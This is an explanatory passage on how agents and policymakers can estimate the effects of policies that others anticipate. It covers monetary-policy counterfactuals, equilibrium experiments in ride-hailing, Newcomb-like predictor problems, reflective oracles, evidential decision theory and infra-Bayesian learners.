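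One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Suppose a $100,000 machine loses 15% of its value in a year, and the firm's cost of capital is 14%. Using the machine for a year costs $114,000 minus its remaining value of $85,000, or $29,000. A permanent 10% credit makes new machines cheaper, which also lowers the value of used ones, so the yearly cost falls by 10%, or $2,900.

Now suppose the government offers the credit for only one year at a time, and after each year without it, the credit has a one-in-five chance of returning. In a year with the credit, a machine costs $102,600 including the cost of capital and will still be worth $85,000, so using it costs $17,600. In a year without the credit, using it costs $30,700, because the possible return of the credit lowers the machine's expected value to $83,300. The temporary credit reduces the yearly cost by $13,100, about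 4.5 times as much as the permanent one. Lucas used this ratio to criticize estimates that treated every tax change as permanent.

In his model of inflation, the policy effect disappears altogether. When a firm can charge more than it expected, it does not know whether demand for its product has risen or all prices have risen, so it produces somewhat more. Unexpected inflation therefore raises output. But if the central bank keeps inflation higher, firms come to expect it and output returns to normal.

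Economists usually estimate the effects of interest rates from *policy shocks*, changes that the central bank's usual rule does not explain. These show what happens when the bank departs from its rule while people still expect it to follow the rule later. In 1995, Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed simulating a new rule as a series of these shocks, one in each period. The simulated people never expect the next shock, though real people would probably notice if the shocks kept going in the same direction. In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) calculated the shocks that the US Federal Reserve would have needed to follow its best path in 2006 and 2007. They were large for several quarters in a row, which makes it less plausible that people would have continued to find them unexpected.

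### Adding announcements to surprises

*What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) proves that economists can evaluate a different rule if they also know the effects of announcements about future policy. The proof assumes that people's decisions depend on which interest rates they expect, but not on why they expect them. If a firm expects a rate of 5% next year, it makes the same plans whether the central bank's rule requires that rate or the bank has announced an exception.

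A surprise changes today's rate, and an announcement changes the rate people expect in the future. Economists who know the effect of a change at every future date can combine these effects to produce the path of rates people would expect under the new rule. People would then behave as they would under that rule.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that oil becomes more expensive and affects the economy for two years. The bank's current rule raises the interest rate by 1.5 points for each point of extra inflation, and we want to know what would happen if it raised the rate by 2 points instead:

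| | Rate this year | Rate next year | Inflation this year | Inflation next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock under the current rule | +6 | +4.5 | +4 | +3 |
| Surprise: 1 point more this year | +1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Announcement: 1 point more next year | 0 | +1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Total | +7 | +5.5 | +3.5 | +2.75 |

In the bottom row, the rate rises by twice as much as inflation in both years, as the new rule requires, so the total shows what would happen under that rule. If we used only surprises, we would predict that inflation rises by about 3.67 points this year instead of 3.5, because we would miss the effect of people expecting a higher rate next year.

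In general, the outcomes under the new rule are

new outcomes = old outcomes + Θν

where ν lists the sizes of the surprise and the announcements, and Θ contains their effects per unit. Economists choose ν so that the new rule holds at every date. They don't need to know why people respond as they do, or even what the old rule was.

An agent in the two-box bandit could do something similar. It could learn the direct term by one-boxing slightly more often without telling the predictor, and the response term by announcing a higher probability of one-boxing without changing its behaviour. But the second method works only if the predictor believes the announcement, and the predictor might stop believing the agent if its announcements were often false.

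McKay and Wolf need two main assumptions. First, policy must affect people only through the rates they expect. This fails if the bank knows more about the economy than the public, because people treat a change in the rate as information, and what they infer from it depends on the rule. Second, the effects must be linear, so that a change twice as large has twice the effect. Linearity may be a reasonable assumption for a rule that responds somewhat more strongly to booms and recessions, but McKay and Wolf warn against using their method for a change in the inflation target. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) combines their theorem with a related result and calls the equivalence it relies on "a scope condition rather than a resolution of the Lucas critique".

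### What past rate changes can show

The theorem requires knowing the effects of announcements about every future date, but economists have only a few kinds of shock to work with. McKay and Wolf used two, one that changed rates briefly and one that changed them more gradually. To estimate how the American economy would have responded to a shock to investment technology under five alternative rules, they chose the mix of the two shocks that came closest to each rule. This worked well for four of the rules but not for a fixed interest rate.

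These shocks contain more than surprises about today's rate. *Control VAR* (2025) points out that a surprise can also carry news about later policy changes that would have happened anyway, so its measured effect includes the effects of those changes. McKay and Wolf's method can use such a mixture if the news is only about policy, because the method needs only the whole path of rates that people come to expect.

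Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026), in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, found a more serious limitation, which is that nearly all the known shocks changed interest rates only briefly. They therefore used economic models to estimate the effects of longer-lasting changes, after fitting the models to the evidence on brief ones. In one application, they asked how much the economy would have fluctuated between 1960 and 2019 if the Federal Reserve had followed a rule designed to limit swings in output and inflation and sudden changes in the interest rate:

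| | Volatility of output | Volatility of inflation | Volatility of the interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 3.05 | 1.98 | 2.93 |
| New rule, from evidence alone | 2.15 | 1.80 | 2.84 |
| New rule, with four models | 1.54 to 1.80 | 1.63 to 1.68 | 3.50 to 3.75 |

Under the new rule, output would have been an estimated 29% less volatile based on the evidence alone, and 41% to 49% less volatile based on the models. The first estimate is lower partly because the known shocks can only approximate the new rule. Both estimates imply that the Federal Reserve could have made output much steadier.

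The four models agree less about what the Federal Reserve could have done about the inflation that began in 2021, because the answer depends on the effects of long-lasting rate changes. In two of the models, firms and unions take full account of news about the future when they set prices and wages, and the Federal Reserve could have reduced inflation immediately by announcing higher future rates, with little or no short-run loss of output. In the other two, firms and unions give news about the next quarter only 65% of that weight, and news about a year ahead only 18%, so the announcements achieve little. All four models fit the evidence on brief rate changes about equally well, so we cannot use that evidence to determine which answer is right.

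The estimates are also uncertain, and Kitagawa and Martinalli show that ignoring this uncertainty leads to worse decisions. They compared a policymaker who treats the estimates as exact with one who considers the range of plausible values. In simulations, the first policymaker's typical regret was almost 8 times as high as the second's when policy worked through surprises, and 3 times as high when it worked through announcements. For 2006 and 2007, the second policymaker would have raised rates and then partly lowered them, whether using surprises or announcements. For the first policymaker, the direction of the recommended change depended on which of the two was used.

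### Slightly different pay for each driver

A ride-hailing company faces a similar problem when it decides how much to pay drivers. If it pays a few drivers more, they will work more often. But if it pays all of them more, many will work and each will get fewer rides, which makes working less attractive. An experiment on a few drivers therefore overestimates how many more would work if everyone's pay rose.

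The company could change everybody's pay from day to day, but rain or a concert may affect its profits more than the pay change does. Adding more drivers to the experiment does not help, because the weather affects them all at once.

Wager and Xu (2019), in *Experimenting in Equilibrium*, propose tossing a coin for each driver to decide whether to raise or lower their pay by the same small amount. Average pay stays the same, so the number of drivers on the road hardly changes. By comparing drivers whose pay went up with those whose pay went down, the company learns how pay affects a driver's decision while the number of rides per driver stays fixed, which corresponds to the direct term.

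The company then calculates the response term from what it knows about how rides are shared out. Suppose a driver whose pay rises by 1% becomes e per cent more likely to work, and each 1% increase in the number of drivers reduces the rides per driver by k per cent. If everyone's pay rises by 1%, the number of drivers grows by g per cent, where

g = e(1 − kg), so g = e/(1 + ek)

Suppose the experiment shows that e is 2, and the company knows that k is 0.5. Then the direct term is 2 and the response term is −1, so g is 1. The number of drivers grows by 1%, half as much as the experiment alone suggests.

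The correction matters little if drivers hardly respond to pay, or if there are so many customers that extra drivers do not reduce anyone's rides. It can be large in other settings, such as college subsidies, where Wager and Xu cite work by James Heckman and co-authors. Subsidizing a few students leaves graduates' wages unchanged, but subsidizing everyone would produce more graduates and so reduce the wage advantage of a degree. In one case that Heckman and his co-authors discuss, ignoring this would make the estimate wrong by about a factor of ten.

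In a large market, the changes in pay can be tiny because the company averages over many drivers. Wager and Xu simulated a company that started with a payment of 30 per unit of work and varied it by 0.5 up or down. After each day it estimated the slope of its profits and adjusted the payment. It soon settled near the best payment, about 17. A company that tried random payments between 10 and 30 on everyone also found a reasonable answer but lost far more money.

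The company must know how the number of drivers affects the rides each one gets, but it doesn't need to know what drivers want or what else they could do with their time. Wager and Xu also assume that drivers affect one another only through how many of them there are, and that they correctly anticipate how much work they will get.

A maker of self-driving cars could vary its cars in the same way, making each one slightly more or less assertive while keeping the fleet's average the same. This would show how a little more assertiveness affects a trip when other drivers expect the average. But the company would still need to know how those drivers would respond to a different average. It can't calculate what other people will come to expect in the way a ride-hailing company can calculate how its rides are shared out.

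### A predictor with a threshold

Both methods work because others respond through something the researcher can track, such as the expected path of interest rates or the number of drivers at work. Both also assume that small changes have small, regular effects. This assumption fails for a predictor that fills the closed box only when the agent's probability of one-boxing is at least 95%.

Below this threshold, the closed box is always empty, so the policy is worth 5(1 − p). From the threshold upwards, the box is always full, and the policy is worth 15 − 5p:

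| Probability of one-boxing, p | Value of the policy, V |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 |
| 0.94 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 10.25 |
| 1 | 10 |

Suppose the agent starts at p = 0.5 and tries 0.45 and 0.55, giving the predictor plenty of time to respond. The predictor leaves the box empty each time, so the response term is zero and the measured slope is −5, which is the correct slope at 0.5. But if the agent keeps following the slope, it will end up always two-boxing and earn 5, when it could have earned 10.25.

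Announcing a small probability would not help, since the predictor ignores any below 95%. An analyst who assumed linear effects would conclude that announcing a large probability has no effect either. Wager and Xu's method also fails, because it requires smooth responses. The agent could correct the estimate if it knew the predictor's rule, but then it would not need the experiment.

An agent that starts above the threshold can also go wrong. At p = 0.97, small changes again give a slope of −5, so the agent gains slightly by one-boxing less. If it keeps lowering p below 0.95, its earnings fall from 10.25 to about 0.25 a round.

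The problem can disappear when the agent faces many predictors with different thresholds. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a share p of the predictors fills the box, which gives the original two-box bandit. Small changes in p then reveal the true slope of 5. Similarly, each driver in the ride-hailing market either works or stays at home, but the total number of drivers working changes gradually. Other people on the road probably also differ in how cautious a car has to be before they cut in front of it.

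With a single predictor, the agent has to make a large change at some point. One large change may be enough if the agent knows that one-boxing more often never makes the predictor less likely to fill the box. The agent can then one-box every time for a while. If the box stays empty, no lower probability of one-boxing would fill it. If the box is full, the agent can search for the threshold by repeatedly halving the range that could contain it, and seven further trials will narrow that range to less than one percentage point.

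## Agents that include themselves in what they predict

An agent can find a predictor's threshold in a few trials only if it already knows that one exists. An agent that does not know how the predictor works could instead list hypotheses about it, give each a starting probability, and revise these probabilities as it sees what happens. This is Bayesian learning, and it works well if one of the listed hypotheses is true. But because the predictor's behavior depends on the agent, a complete hypothesis about the predictor also has to describe the agent, including the agent's own list of hypotheses.

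### A grain of truth

A Bayesian agent's beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they give the true hypothesis a starting probability above zero. The agent's predictions of what it will observe then become accurate in the long run. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that, over any number of rounds, a standard measure of the agent's total prediction error is at most log(1/w), where w is the starting probability of the true hypothesis. Reducing w from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles this limit.

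The condition is hard to meet when agents model each other. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each believes that the other follows a rule of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever". The best response to such beliefs is always another rule of this form, so each player actually follows a rule that the other considers possible. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat possible, the best response is no longer among the rules they consider. For example, a player who may be facing tit-for-tat could want to cooperate again after a defection, which the original rules never do.

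Adding the missing rule may give the other player the same problem. If player 2 adds player 1's best response to its list, player 2's beliefs change, and its own best response may change too. Player 1's list may not include that new response, and so on.

Theorists have often made the learner more powerful than anything it has to predict. AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, considers every environment that a computer program could generate, but no program can carry out AIXI's own calculations. AIXI's hypotheses therefore don't include a world with a second AIXI.

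### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues solve the problem by giving every program access to a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with a probability above p?" That program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

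This last rule prevents a paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always said yes, the program would output 0, and if it always said no, the program would output 1, so both answers would be false. The oracle therefore says yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and the rules permit any answer in that case. The man in Damascus avoids the paradox in the same way, by tossing a fair coin.

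An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, a and b, whose values lie between 0 and 1. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ + ½ · (value of a − value of b)

and asks whether this is above 1/2. If a is worth 0.6 and b is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle says yes and the agent takes a. If the two are worth the same, the oracle's random answer decides. An agent that works like this is itself a program with access to the oracle. It can therefore have all such programs among its hypotheses, including other agents of its own kind.

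No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues prove that a program can approximate one. The program's guesses eventually settle on consistent answers, although nobody can tell when they have settled.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players who know their own payoffs in a repeated game and have a grain of truth eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) apply this theorem to the construction above in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They show that players have a grain of truth if they consider every strategy that a program with the oracle could follow. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round come to choose each side about half the time, even though Bayesian players don't have to randomize.

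Earlier theorems had suggested this was impossible. One of them assumes that every random strategy on the list has a deterministic counterpart that only takes actions to which the random strategy gives some minimum probability. The oracle's list contains random strategies without such a counterpart, so the theorem does not apply. But the players must all use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for real people, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture.

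In a Nash equilibrium, each agent takes the others' strategies as given. Those strategies can respond to past actions, so these agents do consider how others will later react to what they do now. A patient agent with correct beliefs would one-box against the predictor that looks at the last hundred rounds. But suppose the predictor instead reads the agent's program and uses the oracle to compute how likely the agent is to one-box. The agent takes the predictor's program and its result as given, so it treats the contents of the box as independent of today's choice. It knows the act effect but ignores the policy effect, so it two-boxes. The predictor expects this, and the agent earns 5 a round.

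### What Thompson sampling adds

Agents that do not know which game they are playing can get stuck even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies. One player repeats heads, heads, tails and wins when the coins match, which happens in two thirds of rounds. The other always plays heads and wins the remaining third, but could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. Each player starts out almost certain that any departure from its routine would bring a reward of zero forever, so neither departs. Both correctly predict what they observe, but they never observe what would happen if they departed, so they never correct their beliefs about it.

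Thompson sampling, which the casino algorithm applied to slot machines, gets such agents unstuck. Here the agent draws an entire world at random according to its current beliefs, spends a long stretch doing what would be best in that world, and then draws again. The stretch has to cover nearly all the future reward the agent cares about. If each round counts 1% less than the one before, covering 95% of future reward takes about 300 rounds. Eventually the losing player draws a world in which playing tails is safe, plays tails, and learns that it is safe.

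Leike and colleagues show that if all agents choose this way, the probability that a given agent's policy is within any small margin of its best response approaches 1. This holds in every game that a computer could run, even if the agents don't know at first that other players exist.

The long stretches give others time to react, like the blocks a learner uses against an adversary with limited memory. A patient agent can therefore learn the policy effect if others respond to its past actions. If the predictor responds to the agent's program instead, the agent still converges to a best response, which is to two-box.

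The guarantee is also limited because it compares the agent with the best it can still achieve after its past actions, so an agent that ruins its prospects in an early trial and then does as well as it still can counts as a success. The agents also generally do not learn what would happen in situations they never reach.

### Agents that treat their choices as evidence

These agents keep their own choices separate from the world they predict. In the framework of Meulemans and colleagues, each hypothesis is instead a *universe*, which describes both what the agent does and what it observes. After acting, the agent updates its beliefs on its action and then on the result.

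An action can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. Meulemans and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose an agent thinks that the other player is a copy that will make the same choice with probability s, and otherwise is equally likely to do either. Its expected rewards are

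Cooperating: 2s + (1 − s) · 1 = 1 + s

Defecting: 1s + (1 − s) · 2 = 2 − s

The agent therefore cooperates if s is above 1/2. An agent that treated the other player's choice as independent of its own would defect regardless of s, because defecting earns 1 more against either choice.

This is evidential decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues adopt it because it allows new forms of cooperation, and because today's language models also predict what comes next given everything so far, including their own outputs. An agent that follows the theory could act on a spurious correlation, as in Schwarz's smoking example, if it mistakes a coincidence for a real similarity.

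Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents should expect similarities between agents, since worlds with similar agents are simpler to describe. Their idealized agents roughly halve a universe's starting probability for every extra bit in its description. Suppose each player's program takes 100 bits. A universe with two unrelated programs takes about 200 bits, while one in which both players run the same program might take 110. The agent then starts out considering the shared-program universe about 2⁹⁰ times as likely as any particular universe with two unrelated programs.

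They construct lists of universes that give such agents a grain of truth, using either a reflective oracle or a new kind of predictor that can reason about agents that use it. They also prove that in repeated games, these agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs and those beliefs correctly predict what it observes.

### What the equilibrium leaves open

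The equilibrium hardly constrains beliefs about actions that the agent never takes. Suppose an agent in the two-box bandit has always two-boxed and found the closed box empty. If it one-boxed today, the action could have two explanations. Its program might have been set to switch today, in which case the predictor foresaw the switch and filled the box. Or the action might be a random slip that the predictor did not foresee, in which case the box is empty. If the agent gives the first explanation probability s, it expects 10s from one-boxing and 5 from two-boxing.

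If s is above 1/2, the agent one-boxes and finds out whether it was right. If s is below 1/2, it keeps two-boxing and never finds out, even if the predictor would have foreseen a switch to one-boxing. Values of s on either side of 1/2 fit everything the agent has seen, so its starting beliefs determine whether it permanently earns 10 or 5 a round.

A Bayesian player that treats others' choices as independent of its own can learn the act effect of an action without trying it. If it knows the payoffs and correctly predicts the other player's next move, it can calculate what any action would earn in that round. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the other player's move cannot do this, because it expects that move to depend on which action it chooses. Meulemans and colleagues therefore need additional conditions to show that their agents reach an equilibrium that reflects how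 similar the agents really are. Without such conditions, an agent is only guaranteed to learn what follows the actions it takes. If it often takes both actions and the predictor foresees them, it does learn the policy effect.

An agent that predicts its own actions may also fail to learn about a world in which nothing else predicts it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a version of AIXI that predicts its actions and observations as a single sequence. A hypothesis gains probability by predicting either the actions or the observations well, so one that is wrong about the world might survive because it predicts the agent well. Wyeth and Hutter consider a world in which each observation copies the agent's last action, and prove that for some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident of this pattern.

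No program could generate those sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent's own choices ever would. In this theory, the agent's probabilities do not automatically add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter also show that if the agent rescales them so that they do, it learns any deterministic world. It is not known whether this also works for worlds with random events. Agents with a reflective oracle avoid the problem because their own behaviour is among their hypotheses.

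### Choosing the best worst case

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* in 2020 for agents that cannot have an exact description of the world among their hypotheses. A hypothesis can be a set of possible worlds, such as all those in which a slot machine pays out between 30% and 70% of the time. The agent does not assign probabilities within the set. It chooses the policy whose worst-case reward across the set is highest. A hypothesis can therefore be true without specifying most of how the predictor works, which makes it much easier for the agent to have a grain of truth.

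Infra-Bayesian agents also update differently from ordinary Bayesian agents, which discard the possibilities that an observation has ruled out. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps the reward it expected from those possibilities as a constant in its calculations. Without this constant, a different world could become the worst one after an observation, and the agent might abandon a plan it had good reason to make.

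The set of possible worlds can depend on the agent's policy. For a predictor that foresees the agent's choice, Kosoy and Appel use a device they call *Nirvana*. The hypothesis contains one world for each prediction, and promises an infinite reward if the agent does something that the predictor did not foresee. In the two-box problem with a perfect predictor, this gives:

| Policy | Full box, one-boxing predicted | Empty box, two-boxing predicted | Worst case |
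|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 10 | ∞ | 10 |
| Always two-box | ∞ | 5 | 5 |

The agent looks only at the worst case, so it ignores the worlds in which the prediction is wrong, and it one-boxes.

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learner for simple repeated choices. In Newcomb's problem, their agent one-boxed only if the predictor's accuracy, c, was above 55%. To see why, suppose the agent one-boxes with probability p. The predictor then puts $10 in the closed box with probability (2c − 1)p + (1 − c), while the open box always contains $1. The value of the policy is

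V = 10[(2c − 1)p + (1 − c)] + (1 − p)

Raising p changes this at a rate of 10(2c − 1) − 1, which is positive if c is above 0.55. The −1 is the loss from the open box, and the 10(2c − 1) comes from the predictor's response. The agent calculated this policy effect from the payoffs and the accuracy that Aryal and colleagues had given it. Nothing was left uncertain, so the worst-case rule made no difference.

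The rule did matter in two experiments with slot machines. In one, the first machine's chance of paying out could be anything from 30% to 70% and the second's anything from 40% to 80%, and an unknown mechanism could change both in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always played the second machine, because that machine's worst case was 40% instead of 30%. It did so even if the first machine kept paying out more, since an adversary could be using those payouts to lure the agent. At worst, it would earn 0.3 less per round than on the better machine, while an agent that always played the first could earn 0.5 less. An ordinary Bayesian agent's choice would depend on its prior, and with a uniform prior it would also have chosen the second.

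In the other experiment, one machine paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent did not know which was which. In risky worlds, the better machine also occasionally cost the player 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent gave no probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents in this table did, and always chose the machine that currently looked better:

| Risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
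|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution protected the agent from a badly wrong prior but gave it no advantage over a correct one. In safe worlds, the cautious agent's median regret was 39.6, the amount it would lose by choosing the worse machine 99 times. It had learned which machine paid out more often and avoided it, because in the worst case the machine that paid out more often was the trap.

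Neither experiment with slot machines included a predictor, so Aryal and colleagues have not shown that the agent can learn a policy effect from experience. The worst-case rule could prevent such learning. An agent in the two-box bandit might not know whether the closed box is always empty or the predictor fills it according to the agent's policy. If the agent considers only the worst case, it will never try one-boxing, because one-boxing earns 5 less per round if the box is always empty. The theory also allows agents to assign ordinary probabilities to hypotheses. An agent that assigned even a small probability to the second hypothesis would find one-boxing worth trying if enough rounds remained.

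Aryal and colleagues' program handles only small sets of hypotheses and only problems without a sequence of states. Its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Testing advice

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, 2023) uses hypotheses that do not describe the world. Each one recommends an action and predicts the reward for it, and the agent tests the hypothesis by taking the action it recommends.

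The agent also estimates the reward from its own choice in each round. In the long run, these estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must also keep testing that hypothesis. The agent may reject it only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

An auction among hypotheses can produce an agent that includes itself in what it predicts. Each hypothesis has a budget and bids the reward it promises. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Against the predictor that is right nine times out of ten, one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 6. A hypothesis that recommends two-boxing and promises 14 loses an average of 8 each time it wins the auction, and eventually runs out of money. One that recommends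 one-boxing and promises 9 breaks even on average and can keep winning, so the agent learns to one-box.

The agent needs no causal model for this, and no beliefs about what other actions would have earned. This avoids the failure in the 5-and-10 problem, where a rich trader's bet about taking 10 was void as long as the agent took 5. Here a hypothesis that recommends 10 predicts a higher reward than the agent is getting, so the agent has to test it. Hypotheses can influence the agent only by recommending something better, so a warning that an action would be disastrous has no effect. The two players stuck in their routines in matching pennies would therefore have had to try something else.

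What the agent learns still depends on the predictor. If the predictor foresees the tests, their results reflect the policy effect, as in the example. If it knows only that the agent nearly always two-boxes, the closed box is usually empty when the agent tests one-boxing, and the agent rejects the advice to one-box. The agent also learns the act effect if the predictor extrapolates from past actions, because a hypothesis gets credit only for the reward in the round it controls.

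Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer also show that when such agents play against each other, they can settle on any outcome that gives every player more than it could guarantee for itself. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player can guarantee 1 by defecting, so both mutual cooperation and many less equal arrangements are possible.

The drawback of this openness is that the agent must keep testing any advice that sounds good enough until that advice has failed often enough. In a risky world, the agent would test a hypothesis that recommended the trapped machine and find out about the trap by losing 1,000.
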